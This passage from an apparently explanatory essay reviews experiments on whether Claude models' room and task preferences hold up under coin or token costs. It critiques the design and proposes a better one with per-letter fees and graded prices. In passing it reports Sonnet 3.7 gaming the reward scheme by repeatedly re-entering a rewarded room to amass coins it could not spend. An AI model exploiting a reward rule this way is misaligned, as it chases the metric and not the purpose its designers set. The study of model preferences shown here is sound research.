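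Some sessions had no economic rules. In others, after reading four letters, the agent received 200 coins and learned that rooms now had entry fees of 20 coins for its favourite, 10 each for the coding and repetitive-task rooms, and 2 for the criticism room. In a third condition, the agent earned coins for entering rooms, including 2 for the favourite and 20 for the criticism room. Each model had ten sessions per condition. The table shows the average share of letters read in the favourite room, which would be 25% if the agent read equally in all four.

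| Model | No coins | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4's preference survived economic pressure. Its favourite letters' share of its reading fell by only 5.6 percentage points when there were fees. Judging by the variation between sessions, the standard error is about 4.3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. Opus 4 also read more letters overall with fees, 16.6 per session instead of 10.7, and the number of favourites it read rose from 4.6 to 6.0. Their share fell because its reading in the other rooms increased more, so it did not clearly give anything up.

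Sonnet 4 did respond to the fees. Its share fell by 27 points, nearly five standard errors, and its favourite letters fell from 9.8 to 3.8 per session. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear favourite room without fees, so its flat result doesn't show how much it would give up to keep one.

### Why the fees put little pressure on the agents

Opus 4's recorded final balances ranged from 128 to 198 of the original 200 coins, and Sonnet 3.7's from 158 to 188. Coins were never scarce, so an agent had no reason to give up a favourite letter to afford anything else. Time was scarcer, and Opus 4 spent much of it waiting and writing reflections.

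Agents also paid the fee each time they entered a room, not for each letter they read, so an agent could read all 80 letters for 42 coins by entering each room once. The best way to save coins was to move less often and read more in each room, including the favourite one. The share of favourite letters is therefore a poor measure of the response to these fees, since an agent could respond perfectly without lowering it.

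Sonnet 4 apparently misunderstood the rule. Tagliabue and Dung report that it didn't realise it could pay once, then stay in a room and keep reading. If it thought each favourite letter cost 20 coins, it would have expected 200 coins to buy only ten. Its large drop may therefore have been a sensible response to a price it had misunderstood. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins, even though it had plenty and the software displayed its balance. Both cases suggest that the models' interpretation of the announcement mattered more than the deductions.

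The experiment cannot test this suggestion, because every session with fees also announced them. The announcement also listed the favourite room as the most expensive and the criticism as the cheapest, which strongly hints at what the experimenters wanted to see. The fees never varied, so the experiment also cannot show the fee at which a model would switch.

Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that the coins had no stated purpose, but the models still collected them. When rooms gave rewards, Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly left and re-entered the room with the criticism, and ended with an average of 1,150 coins that it could not spend. A model that accumulates useless coins may also avoid spending them simply because its total would fall.

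### Tasks that the model has to finish

In more recent work, models faced at least one real cost. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting items in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. A general preference for brevity does not explain this difference, because it would apply to both kinds of task.

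This trade-off involves work that the model actually does, but the model chooses from a description of that work, and choosing a long task doesn't leave it with fewer resources for the next one. The experiment is good evidence that the model prefers some tasks to others, but it doesn't test whether a model changes its behaviour when a charge changes.

What a model favours may also depend more on the role in the prompt than on the model itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified an internal direction that predicted which tasks a model would choose, and found that pushing the model along it changed those choices. The push made an evil persona more evil, but changed the ordinary assistant's stance and willingness. Experimenters should therefore establish what an agent favours under the same prompt they will use in the cost experiment.

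### Rebuilding the four rooms

A better version of the room experiment would deduct a fee for each letter from a single token balance and have no time limit. Replies would be free but short, so that only the choice of letters uses up the balance. As in the earlier designs, the agent would learn the fees from practice letters, not from the prompt.

Suppose an agent reads 30 letters without a budget and clearly favours one room. The experimenter then gives it a balance of 10,000 tokens and charges 500 per letter in every room, so it can read 20 letters. The agent reads 12 in its favourite room and eight elsewhere.

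Next, the experimenter doubles the fee in the favourite room to 1,000 tokens and raises the opening balance to 16,000, which is enough to repeat the old selection (12 × 1,000 + 8 × 500). An agent that instead reads six favourite letters and 20 others also uses all 16,000 tokens, but its favourite share falls from 60% to 23%. It has given up six favourite letters that the balance would still have covered. Repeating the test with 16,000 tokens and the old fee would show whether the larger balance alone changes the share.

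To measure the effect of words, the experimenter adds a sentence that puts the favourite room's fee at about 1,000 tokens, while the software still deducts 500. The sentence should call the figure an estimate, for the reasons that apply to any mismatched price. The results would favour different explanations:

| What drives the choice | Fee doubles, prompt says nothing | Prompt states double, fee unchanged |
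|---|---|---|
| What letters actually cost | Favourite share falls | Share may fall at first, then recovers |
| Words about cost | No change | Share falls and stays low |
| A fixed reading routine | No change | No change |
| General caution as the balance falls | Fewer letters in every room, tokens left over | No change |

If sessions vary as much as Opus 4's did, the experimenter needs around 50 sessions per condition, rather than ten, for a good chance of detecting a difference of 5.6 points.

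The experimenter should then raise the fee to 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens, compensating the balance each time, until the agent mostly stops reading its favourite letters. Repeating this with the fee on the agent's second-favourite room would allow the same comparison as the hermit crab experiment. If the agent gives up both rooms at the same fee, it may only be following a rule against letters above a certain fee. If it accepts higher fees for the room it favours more, the fee it accepts depends on what it would lose, as did the voltage the crabs tolerated.
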